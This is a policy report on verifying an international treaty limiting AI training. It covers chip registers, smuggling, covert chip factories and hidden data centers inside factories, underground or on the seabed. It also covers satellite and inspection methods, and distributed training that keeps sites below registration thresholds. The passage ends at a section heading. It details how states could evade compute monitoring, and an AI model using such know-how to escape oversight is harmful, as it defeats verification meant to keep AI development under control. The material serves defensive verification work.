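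The auditors had counted stickers and metal boxes. Inspectors could have picked a few machines themselves, switched them on and timed a calculation that only genuine chips could finish quickly. They could also have checked whether the building had room for the servers. Prosecutors wrote, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, that the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use so many. The lack of room was a giveaway, like the excess electricity at Tarmiya.

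Better inspections cost money. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends reserving on-site visits for high-risk exports because they take so much labor, and warns that video tours, though cheaper, are easier to stage or fake with AI. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably earned about $140 million from three reported deals, more than double what the responsible US agency spent on export enforcement in a year.

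### How a chip register would work

Most treaty proposals include a register that tracks each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the basic version, in which the manufacturer puts a unique identifier on every chip and each producer, seller and reseller reports every transfer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds customs officers who check shipments against the register and outside auditors who visit large data centers.

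Counting chips starts at the factory, where Baker suggests permanently monitoring everything that leaves and checking what the factory buys. If a plant buys enough silicon wafers for a million chips but reports making 800,000, it has to explain the difference with its scrap rate, which inspectors can compare with its rate in other months and the rates at other plants.

The register then has to stay accurate when chips are resold, the stage at which the Super Micro servers disappeared. The obvious safeguard is for the seller and buyer to report each transfer separately, so that a mismatch shows up within days. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University's CSET, argues that a single body should know where each chip is supposed to be, however often it changes hands. It proposes combining inspections with location checks by the chips themselves.

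Inspectors would then check the register against the actual chips by examining a random sample. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the register lists one million chips or a hundred million. If only 0.1% are missing, the sample has to be 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling works only if inspectors choose the chips at the last moment and can tell a real one from a replica.

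Scrapping is the easiest stage to neglect. Millions of chips would leave the register legitimately each year as they failed or owners replaced them. A violator could report a working chip as dead and ship it to a hidden site. Baker lists theft from chip destruction facilities as a separate route to a secret stockpile. Inspectors would have to test a sample to confirm that the chips were the ones on the list, then watch the destruction.

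People inside the industry can corrupt any of these stages. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the sale of 130 Nvidia B300 servers to Chinese customers, and called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure. A register that relied on the manufacturer's statements would have depended on that manager's colleagues. Inspectors' counts and customers' reports would give the register other sources.

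The register also needs a starting inventory, and the chips already sold are hard to trace. Epoch AI has not traced 4.5 million frontier chips to a major owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it attributes 1.12 million of these to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Governments could do better with access to sales records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the proposed US-China deal that Forethought criticized, cites an estimate by the deal's designers that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Out of 20 million chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 300,000.

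### Small losses over twenty years

Suppose states hold the declared stock at 20 million H100e, close to the world total at the end of 2025, and replace chips as they wear out. Also suppose a small, fixed share of the stock disappears from the register each year. The table gives the hidden stock after twenty years, excluding any chips already missing at the start.

| Lost each year | Hidden chips never retire | They fail after 10 years | They fail after 5 years |
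|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (20,000) | 400,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.5% (100,000) | 2 million | 1 million | 500,000 |
| 2% (400,000) | 8 million | 4 million | 2 million |

The bottom row roughly matches smuggling in 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate for that year alone is 480,000 H100e, about 2% of the world's stock. Losses at that rate would be hard to miss in a working register. The top row is more worrying, because a discrepancy of 0.1% a year could be mistaken for clerical error. Even if chips last only five years, the missing ones would accumulate to ten times the number needed to perform 10²⁵ operations in a month.

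If hidden chips never retire, the stock grows for as long as the treaty lasts. If they fail after a fixed time, the stock stops growing once as many chips fail each year as are added, so a twenty-year-old regime is no worse off than a five- or ten-year-old one. This is reassuring only to the extent that chips retire because they wear out. Companies usually replace chips that still run, because newer models do more work for the same electricity. A government that wanted a secret reserve could accept the higher power bill, or store the chips switched off, in which case they would wear very slowly. A ten-year-old chip loses most of its value for competing with a rival who keeps buying better hardware, but it loses none for exceeding a fixed ceiling, and algorithmic progress makes it more useful every year.

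Keeping a running total of discrepancies across years can help inspectors detect gradual theft. Honest mistakes leave some chips missing from their registered locations and others present where the register lists none, while theft only leaves chips missing. A country that comes up 0.1% short every year for ten years probably has a different problem from one whose errors cancel out, although no single year's count would distinguish them.

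### Hidden chip factories

A perfect register would still miss chips from an undeclared factory. Today, making the best chips in secret is close to impossible. Fewer than 20 plants make them, as Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the two. A secret factory would need machines from a supplier that inspectors can watch, and a steady supply of wafers, gases and spare parts. It would also be a very large building that draws power around the clock.

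*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to detect and prevent secret chip production. States could look for new plants under construction, restrict the sale of machines and materials, and inspect working plants to check how many chips they make and whose designs they use. If a treaty closed a plant, states could use satellite images and electricity readings to confirm that it stayed closed.

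Cheating inside a declared factory is easier. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. An inspector at TSMC's gate could have counted all those chips correctly and noticed nothing wrong, because the deception was about who was buying them. Baker also describes how a declared plant could hide undeclared machines, whose power use and deliveries would blend in with the rest of the plant's. Inspectors would have to walk the production floor to find them.

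Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical parts such as EUV machines could probably prevent covert production "for years". That would suit a temporary pause but not a permanent ceiling, because the protection depends on knowledge that few people have now, and knowledge spreads over time. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, already produces AI chips for Huawei without EUV machines, using an older and more widespread kind of lithography. If several states learned to build their own tools, inspectors could no longer rely on ASML's order book and would have to watch toolmakers in each of those states, as well as the companies that supply them with mirrors and lasers.

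Koopmanschap and Barten accept that secret factories will become feasible as the compute needed for a violation falls, but they are not very worried. A factory will remain larger than the data center that uses its chips, so inspectors would lose the ability to find the data center before they lost the ability to find the factory. That is true at any one moment, but over decades it matters more that a factory keeps producing. A small plant might process 1,000 wafers a month, where large ones process tens of thousands. Each wafer holds about 60 large AI chips, so if half of them worked, the plant would produce 360,000 chips a year. Even if its outdated methods gave each chip only a tenth of an H100's computing power, that would be 36,000 H100e a year, more than the top row of the table. After a few years the owner could demolish the plant and keep the chips. The owner would also have difficulty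 getting high-bandwidth memory, which is a reason to put memory in the register too.

### If the buyer's government cooperates

A treaty would probably be enforced under much better conditions than the US export controls, which China's government never agreed to. Chinese law lets dealers sell smuggled servers, and American inspectors have few staff and must work mostly in third countries. The deal that Astral Codex Ten describes would put auditors from both sides in the chip factories and open the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Each state could also make it a crime to own an unregistered chip, so that finding even one would justify an investigation. Private smuggling would almost certainly shrink, probably to far below the 2025 rate of 2% a year.

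The cooperation would be least reliable when the government itself is the violator, which is the case that matters most. Iraq was a member of the NPT in good standing while it built Tarmiya. A state running a covert project could order its customs service and scrapyards to falsify their records, but it could not easily falsify the count at a factory in another country. A register would therefore constrain states that import all their chips much more than states that make their own, as the United States and China do. Inspectors at the gates of American and Chinese factories would matter more than customs checks elsewhere.

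Cooperation would also remove much of the evidence that exists now. Epoch AI could estimate the size of the smuggling trade because dealers advertise, brokers talk to reporters, and US prosecutors publish what they find. A government stockpiling chips from its own factories would have no reason to advertise, and its prosecutors would publish nothing. The 25% detection rate, which is based on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, would then be much too high.

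CNAS wants the United States to pay people who report smuggling, through a program modeled on a financial whistleblower program that has helped bring in at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. Such rewards suit smuggling chains like the one in the Super Micro case, which involved brokers, executives and freight handlers in several countries, any of whom might have reported it for the money. Rewards are less suited to chips that a state makes in its own factory and sends to its own hidden site, because far fewer people handle them and the state's police can reach them all.

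## One large hidden data center

Suppose a covert project gathers unregistered chips with the computing power of 100,000 H100s at one site. That is about a tenth of the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. Running at 40% of peak speed, the site would perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. It would reach 10²⁷, the loosest limit in the proposals they compared, in nine or ten months.

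The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts. The rest of the servers and the network between them add much more, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the total at roughly 150 megawatts, or 200 with denser hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, estimates that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts. At that rate the whole site would draw somewhat less, about 120 megawatts, or as much as 110,000 American homes.

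### Signs of a site this large

Construction is the easiest stage to observe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. In that time, anyone who buys satellite pictures can watch workers clear the land, lay foundations, raise steel, add a roof, and install cooling equipment and a substation. Free pictures are good enough for the early stages. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builder has planned.

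These pictures can expose a false statement. In April 2025 the company building a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. A picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures". In any case, it was exaggerating its progress at a site it had announced. A covert project would make no announcement to check against the pictures.

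The next sign is the power supply. If the site uses the public grid, the utility's records will show a large, steady load. But a cryptocurrency mine could produce a similar load, and Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 such mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. The records help only if the utility shares them, and a state-owned utility would not willingly expose its own government's project. Foreign observers can look for the transmission lines and transformers instead.

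A site with its own generators would not appear in the utility's records, but it would need fuel. A gas turbine turns perhaps 40% of the energy in its fuel into electricity, so generating 150 megawatts would take about 850,000 cubic meters of natural gas a day, which would have to come by pipeline. Diesel generators would burn about 900,000 liters a day, enough to fill thirty tanker trucks. Turbines are also visible from above. In Memphis, Tennessee, the AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines at its Colossus data center, but aerial photographs from a local campaign showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones.

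A nuclear reactor could power the site without a pipeline. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing between tens and the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so one to several of that size would be enough. They think a state could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts of training capacity across several places, though not easily. But a reactor typically gives off about two megawatts of waste heat for every megawatt of electricity it produces, and the servers turn that electricity into heat as well, so a site with its own reactor would have to get rid of about 450 megawatts of heat instead of 150.

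Heat is the sign of a data center that no design can remove, because nearly all the power that enters the building has to leave it as heat. The builders can only move the heat, spread it out or put it into water. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group catalogs AI data centers, describes a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. From the number and size of the fans, Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. At about 30 megawatts per tower, the hidden site would need five to seven towers.

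Infrared satellites can detect the heat from a data center. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises images with a resolution of 3.5 meters that show when a data center starts running, often days or weeks before any public announcement. This is a vendor's claim, and SatVu's promise of oversight "regardless of weather" is hard to believe because clouds block infrared light. DataCentreNews UK reports that the company wants to offer the same service for steel and cement plants. Those plants are also hot day and night, so a warm roof shows that something is running but doesn't identify what it is.

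Deliveries and staff also leave evidence. At the usual eight chips per server, the site needs 12,500 servers, as well as transformers, chillers and a lot of network equipment. One reference design uses 292 large switches for 8,192 chips, and the site would need about twelve times as many chips. Baker and colleagues suggest asking data center suppliers for their records, because many of the parts are specialized. They also counted the people credited with building well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers. Anyone who builds or works at the hidden site could tell a foreign government where it is.

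### What satellite surveys find and miss

Epoch AI runs the best-documented public survey. It covered 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46%, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%. Some of the rest is at sites the researchers did not look for, since they give priority to the largest sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024. They warn that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

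Epoch AI recognizes an AI data center by its combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation. A warehouse of the same size has trucks and loading bays around its edges instead. Analysts then estimate the data center's power use from its cooling equipment. About 80% of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the estimate for a 150-megawatt site would usually be between 107 and 210 megawatts. These estimates are accurate enough to tell a large violation from a small one.

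Larger errors come from misreading what is in the picture. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the error because that was far too much for a building of that size. An underestimate would be easier to miss. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but a builder who wanted to avoid attention could accept a lower density.

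A more serious limitation for treaty inspectors is that the survey usually starts with a press report, a company announcement or a permit, and turns to satellite pictures only afterward. After the *New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, researchers searched one county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by chance, including two near a Meta project in Ohio they were already studying. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers without a lead, because the buildings may look too generic.

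Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about sites above 10 megawatts. They rely on a single test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above that size in a small sample but missed all four smaller ones. As far as anyone knows, none of those data centers was hidden. A national search would also depend on the rate of false alarms. If a program scanned 200,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged one in 200, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads alongside the real one. If they had access to both power records and infrared images, they could use them to rule out most of the false leads.

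### Behind factory walls or under rock

The survey methods work best on a site that its owner has not tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site of 100,000 H100e difficult to hide, but they do not rule out that one could be hidden. Teague and colleagues think the most likely hiding places are on land, inside an ordinary-looking industrial building or underground.

Disguising a data center as a factory weakens several signs of its presence. Trucks, workers and heavy power lines attract no attention at a factory, and large buildings often have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. Inspectors can look for a mismatch between the power a factory uses and the goods it makes. An aluminum smelter with a load of 150 megawatts, for example, would produce roughly 90,000 tonnes of metal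 a year. If no ore arrives and no metal leaves, inspectors have reason to ask what the power is for. Inspectors reasoned the same way at Tarmiya.

That test is weaker if the factory is real and the hidden hall takes only part of its power. A smelter drawing 600 megawatts might explain the extra power by claiming to be less efficient than its competitors. Inspectors would then need production records and meter readings accurate enough to reveal a 25 percent discrepancy. An ordinary industrial audit could easily detect a gap that large, but a satellite could not.

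The fullest public guide to underground sites is old. Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999) wrote *Characterization of Underground Facilities* for the Pentagon's research agency as members of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. They reviewed the available methods, repeated the standard verdict that there are "no silver bullets", and recommended combining many sensors with human sources.

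Digging leaves the strongest traces. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 2,000 square meters of floor for 10 megawatts, so the hidden site might need about 30,000. If the halls were six meters high, workers would have to remove 180,000 cubic meters of rock, or nearly 20,000 truckloads. Tunneling in soil also makes the ground above it sink. Over one tunnel in northern England, 4.25 meters wide and 13 meters down, the surface sank 2.2 centimeters in 23 days and 8 centimeters in 504 days. A radar satellite can measure this sinking by comparing two passes over the same spot. Using an old mine would leave much weaker traces because the space already exists. Inspectors would therefore want a list of large mines and a record of which ones had new power lines.

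Vibration sensors can help, but only from nearby. Happer and colleagues describe a tunnel-boring machine, running at about one megawatt, whose vibrations could be measured at the surface 50 meters above. Fans and pumps are much quieter. A sensor would have to be within about 200 to 600 meters of them in solid rock, or 20 to 60 meters in soil, to record their higher frequencies. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat seismic sensing as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search.

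Happer and colleagues thought power lines were more promising. Aircraft carrying magnetic sensors could map even buried cables, and a small device attached to a line could track the current and reveal what kind of equipment was using it. A data center would draw a high, nearly constant current.

Building a data center under rock does not reduce the heat it must release. To carry away 150 megawatts in air that warms by 20°C, fans would have to move about 6,000 cubic meters every second. Water that warms by 10°C would have to flow at 3.6 cubic meters a second, like a small river. Happer and colleagues calculated that an observer on the ground 3 kilometers away, with a lens only 6 centimeters wide, could easily see the air shimmer over a warm vent against a distant background. The shimmer would be almost invisible from above. But the vents of a data center this size would be far larger than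 those of the bunkers they considered, so infrared satellites might detect them, though a river or lake could absorb much of the heat.

Their most discouraging evidence comes from Korea. Between 1974 and 1990, hundreds of American and South Korean personnel searched for tunnels that North Korea had dug under the border. They could drill wherever they liked on their own side, and they knew which strip of land to search. They found four tunnels, mainly thanks to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. Defectors indicated that North Korea had finished about a dozen by the 1970s. Happer and colleagues concluded that structures deeper than about 30 meters are especially hard to find. An infiltration tunnel needs hardly any power or cooling, so a large data center should be easier to detect. But the searchers in Korea had access that treaty inspectors would not normally get.

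### On the seabed

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could put the same 100,000 H100e under the sea. Companies have tried underwater data centers on a small scale, chiefly because seawater makes cooling cheap. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020. The cylinder drew 240 kilowatts, and the hidden site would need more than 600 times as much. The Chinese company Highlander operates the only commercial underwater data centers, off the island of Hainan, in modules of about 400 servers each.

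Power and cooling would not stop a state from building a larger underwater data center. Submarine cables already carry gigawatts, and the sea would absorb the heat. Teague and colleagues imagine 75 to 100 steel pods covering between 1.7 and 9 hectares. Each pod would be 2 megawatts, a size no independently verified underwater pod has yet reached.

Connecting the chips is harder. In a large training run, they constantly exchange data through thousands of cables and switches. Copper cables work over about 3 meters and the usual optical ones over about 50, so builders would have to pack the equipment tightly and arrange it precisely. A state willing to pay could probably manage that. Keeping the connections working is more difficult. Technicians on land spend much of their time unplugging, cleaning and reconnecting optical parts, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod.

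While Meta was training Llama 3, a cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Natick's servers failed only about an eighth as often as servers on land, probably because their cylinder contained dry nitrogen and no people. But Teague and colleagues expect little such benefit for optical connections, which fail for other reasons.

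Software can often restart interrupted work on other machines, so not every interruption requires a repair. If only one interruption in ten permanently disabled an eight-chip server, the site would lose about 38 chips a day, or 14% of its chips in a year. A government could install that many spares at a high cost, but it would still have to raise pods occasionally or accept a shrinking cluster. Teague and colleagues therefore call maintenance a severe but not absolute obstacle, an assessment that would change if robots could reseat a cable underwater.

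They then asked who could detect the pods once the pods were running. To estimate the warming, they divided the power by the amount of water that flows past. In a lake or a sheltered inlet, where the water moves at perhaps half a centimeter a second, 150 megawatts would warm it by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. Satellites could plausibly detect that. On an open coast the current is usually much faster, and the warming would be too small to distinguish from natural variations of 0.3 to 0.5°C.

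Satellites once tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant had a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and released the water at the surface in one place. The newest high-resolution infrared satellite would not help much at sea, because its camera does not record the wavelengths needed to measure water temperature accurately.

Sound is slightly more useful. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that all the pods together would be quieter than a single offshore wind turbine, though this could be off by 15 decibels either way. A floating listening device would have to come within about 5 to 20 kilometers to hear them. A country's territorial waters extend 22 kilometers from its coast, so foreign listeners would usually have to enter them. The US Navy's long-range listening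 network would help little because it relies on a deep layer of ocean that carries sound much farther than shallow coastal water does.

Even a clear recording would not confirm a hidden data center, because ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies. To check, inspectors could send a small robot submarine to map the seabed with sonar. It could cover 9 hectares in a few passes, but the host's sensors would probably detect it. A treaty would need to allow such surveys explicitly.

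The best opportunity to detect the pods comes before they start running. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which requires much the same skill as building large pressure-resistant pods. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions. If one stops broadcasting, radar satellites can often still find it, a method that already helps to catch illegal fishing and sanctions evasion. Repairs would repeatedly bring ships back to the same place.

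This approach would miss a cable that a state laid before monitoring began, or one that passed for part of a wind farm. Teague and colleagues still conclude that a state would more likely build on land, where technicians can easily reach broken machines and equipment can arrive in ordinary trucks. A seabed site would be harder to detect once running, but much harder to build unnoticed. Baker and colleagues add that a state would probably need help from one of the few companies with experience of underwater data centers, whose employees might reveal the project.

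### From a suspicion to an inspection

Satellite pictures and power records can justify an inspection, but they rarely prove a violation. Baker and colleagues list inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement to their six main layers, because inspectors must first learn from another source where to look.

Suppose an analyst notices that a factory has five large cooling towers and no visible products. The analyst then looks for independent evidence, such as infrared images taken at night, building permits, records of transformer sales or a report from an intelligence agency. If this evidence doesn't resolve the suspicion, inspectors ask the government for an explanation. A good answer might end the matter within days, for example if a known chemical company opened its production records. If the answer is poor, they request a challenge inspection.

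At the site, inspectors mainly need to find out what is using 150 megawatts. They can follow the cables from the substation and the cooling pipes from the towers, and compare the outside of the building with the rooms they have seen. The IAEA already checks the design of nuclear plants for hidden rooms and piping, often during construction, and Baker and colleagues propose doing the same for data centers. Inspectors would also interview staff separately and look for AI chips.

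Scher and Thiergart warn that governments will resist visits to data centers that run classified networks. But inspectors only have to check whether a room contains AI chips, which they can do without reading any data, and the government could cover screens and documents beforehand. If inspectors found a large number of chips, that would already be a violation, because the owner should have declared them.

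Inspecting the hardware quickly matters less here than it did in Iraq, where trucks could carry away the most important equipment in a few hours. Removing 12,500 servers at a rate of one a minute would take almost nine days, and removing the cables, cooling equipment and transformers would take even longer. But staff could copy the trained model and erase the original in much less than a day. An inspection with 24 hours' notice could therefore establish that a hidden data center existed without revealing what it had produced.

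Satellites should watch the site from the moment inspectors request access, because a supposed smelter going cold that afternoon, or trucks lining up at the back gate, would also be evidence. A government might refuse the visit. Some refusals would be innocent, so the treaty should specify how long a government may delay and what evidence it can offer instead, such as access to only the substation.

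### When the same work takes less power

Every physical sign of the site depends on how much power its chips need. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that trend continues and the project can obtain the newest chips, the same computing performance would need roughly 38% less power each year.

| Years from now | Power for 100,000 H100e | Cooling equipment to look for |
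|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 MW | Five towers like those in Omaha |
| 3 | 37 MW | One or two such towers |
| 6 | 9 MW | A group of smaller towers or large chillers |
| 10 | 1.4 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |

In a little under six years, the site would drop below 10 megawatts, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to become unreliable. Its electrical load would then resemble that of many other businesses. Underground halls would need less digging, and the warming of a sheltered inlet would be hard to distinguish from normal temperature variation. A seabed site would have fewer pods and so need fewer repairs, although a ship would still have to lay the cable.

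Under a ceiling on capability, these signs could fade sooner. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Combined with the improvement in chips, that would bring the electrical power needed to match today's 150-megawatt site below 10 megawatts in less than two years. A ceiling that restrained research and chip design would slow both trends but probably not stop them.

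Human sources do not weaken in the same way, because a technician who knows about the site can report it whether it draws 150 megawatts or one. Fewer people may know about a smaller site, since it needs fewer builders and AI could take over some of the engineering. But Baker and colleagues expect a covert project to keep some human managers and maintenance workers. Inspectors who get inside could still recognize AI chips, however little power they use.

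Happer and colleagues advised collecting satellite images of suspicious areas as early as possible, so that analysts could later see what had changed. Under a permanent ceiling, an archive that began on the first day would let inspectors examine how a suspicious building was constructed, even decades later.

The timetable applies only to a project that can keep acquiring better chips. The H100s that smugglers have already moved will need as much electricity in 2040 as they do now. If a register kept new chips away from covert projects, a project that wanted 100,000 H100e would have to run old chips, and would still need five large cooling towers or some other way to get rid of 150 megawatts of heat. But better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed, so the project could eventually exceed a fixed capability limit at a much smaller and cooler site.

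## Training spread across many small sites

Even with today's chips, a covert project could keep its sites small by dividing the same 100,000 H100e among a hundred buildings, each with about 1,000 chips and a load of 1.3 megawatts. Satellite surveys would be of little use for finding sites of that size. But the project would train less efficiently and have a hundred sites to keep secret.

### Why chips normally sit side by side

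A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. At each step, groups of chips work through different batches of text and calculate how to change every parameter. They average their results, apply the average, and begin the next step with identical copies of the model. In a modern data center, they exchange these results over links that carry at least 400 gigabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over home internet connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take eight days for a model with 671 billion parameters, and a full training run would take 5,000 years.

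In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training, that makes these exchanges rare. Most later methods build on it. One round works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a set number of steps, often between 30 and 500.
3. The site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, to get a record of how its copy has changed.
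4. It compresses this record and sends it to the other sites or to a central server.
5. The sites or the server average the records and use the average to update the shared model.
6. Every site replaces its own copy with the updated model and starts the next round.

If θ is the shared model and θₘ is the copy at site m after it has trained alone, the average change across M sites is Δ = (1/M) Σ(θ − θₘ). The simplest update sets the new model to θ − αΔ, where α is the step size. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over some of the change from earlier rounds.

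Compression reduces the traffic much further. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes from each block, rounded to two bits, which made each update 146 times smaller. Each site saved what it had not sent and added it to the next round. Since the sites also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, they sent over 4,000 times less data than if they had exchanged full updates at every step.

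The main drawback is that the copies of the model diverge while the sites train separately, so averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, 100 sites would need about 2.5 times as much compute as a single site to produce an equally good model, and 10,000 sites would need six times as much. The loss seems to be smaller for larger models.

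### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, is the largest model publicly known to have been trained to completion over the ordinary internet. Up to 20 sites took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and strangers could join or leave during the run. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. The model scored 67% on a common test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text, scored 66%. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares Covenant-72B to models that users would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

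Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half of the lowest limit in the treaty proposals. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not change that ratio much.

Other projects have split the model itself, so that no participant needs enough memory for all of it. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a run with 100 billion parameters on 48 older A100 chips spread across five American data centers. Sixteen chips together held one copy of the model, and training ran at about 65% of the speed of chips placed side by side. The developers stopped after two days, when the model had processed a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B did, so the run is weak evidence of how good a finished model would be. Pluralis, another developer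 of these methods, used more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips for a model with 7.5 billion parameters.

Large AI companies spread their training over a few very large sites rather than many small ones. Google trained Gemini this way, according to *multicluster training*, and Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing other clusters of over 100,000 chips to spread across sites too. Inspectors could still see sites of that size. But these companies have a commercial reason to improve methods for training across sites, and a covert project could copy those methods.

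### Rahman's test of the rules

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) asks whether a developer could break a limit on training while keeping every site below the size that must be registered. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on AI. He tests the rules in the strictest proposal he found, a 2025 draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. He assumes the violator has a 100-megabit internet connection at each site and about two years to train. He then uses a simulator to estimate the losses from drift, compression and lack of memory.

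| Training compute, after losses from distribution | Sites | Chips (various types) | Hardware cost | Equally good run in one data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 10²⁴ | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | 31,250 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 75,296 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

A developer would hardly need distributed training to exceed the lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP. By Rahman's figures, a single 16-chip site would get about 80% of the way there in two years.

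The last column is lower than the first in the bigger runs because a small site can hold only a small model, which the project then has to train on far more text than is ideal for its size. The last column is the relevant one for a ceiling on capability, although a rule that counts operations would use the first. Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models", which goes further than his table supports. The $3.8 billion network would match a central run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is the estimate he cites for GPT-4, a 2023 model. His figure for GPT-5 is three times higher. He objects that the adjustment for overtraining is too harsh, because developers often overtrain small models on purpose to make them cheaper to use. His objection is fair for moderate overtraining, but the largest network would use about 50 times the ideal amount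 of text.

The estimates also go well beyond the evidence. Rahman fitted his main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extended them to up to 250 times as many copies. He assumes that the violator has tens of trillions of words or word fragments of good training text. He considers it well established that a violator could cross the proposed thresholds, but he is much less certain of the exact figures above 10²⁶.

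Rahman's most specific remedy is to count memory as well as computing speed. Fifty A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times the memory, so they can hold a much larger model without passing the registration threshold. He would require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A violator would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10²⁵ run would cost about 50% more. Methods that split the model could weaken this rule. Each chip in the Orion run had only 80 gigabytes, and *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to avoid training the whole model at every site.

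Rahman also recommends a chip registry with location checks, whistleblower programs and challenge inspections. He expects the registry and whistleblower programs to be highly effective against private groups, but rates no measure above medium effectiveness against a state. His conclusion that combining these measures would make distributed training possible to monitor again is therefore much more convincing for private groups than for states.

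### A hundred sites of a thousand chips

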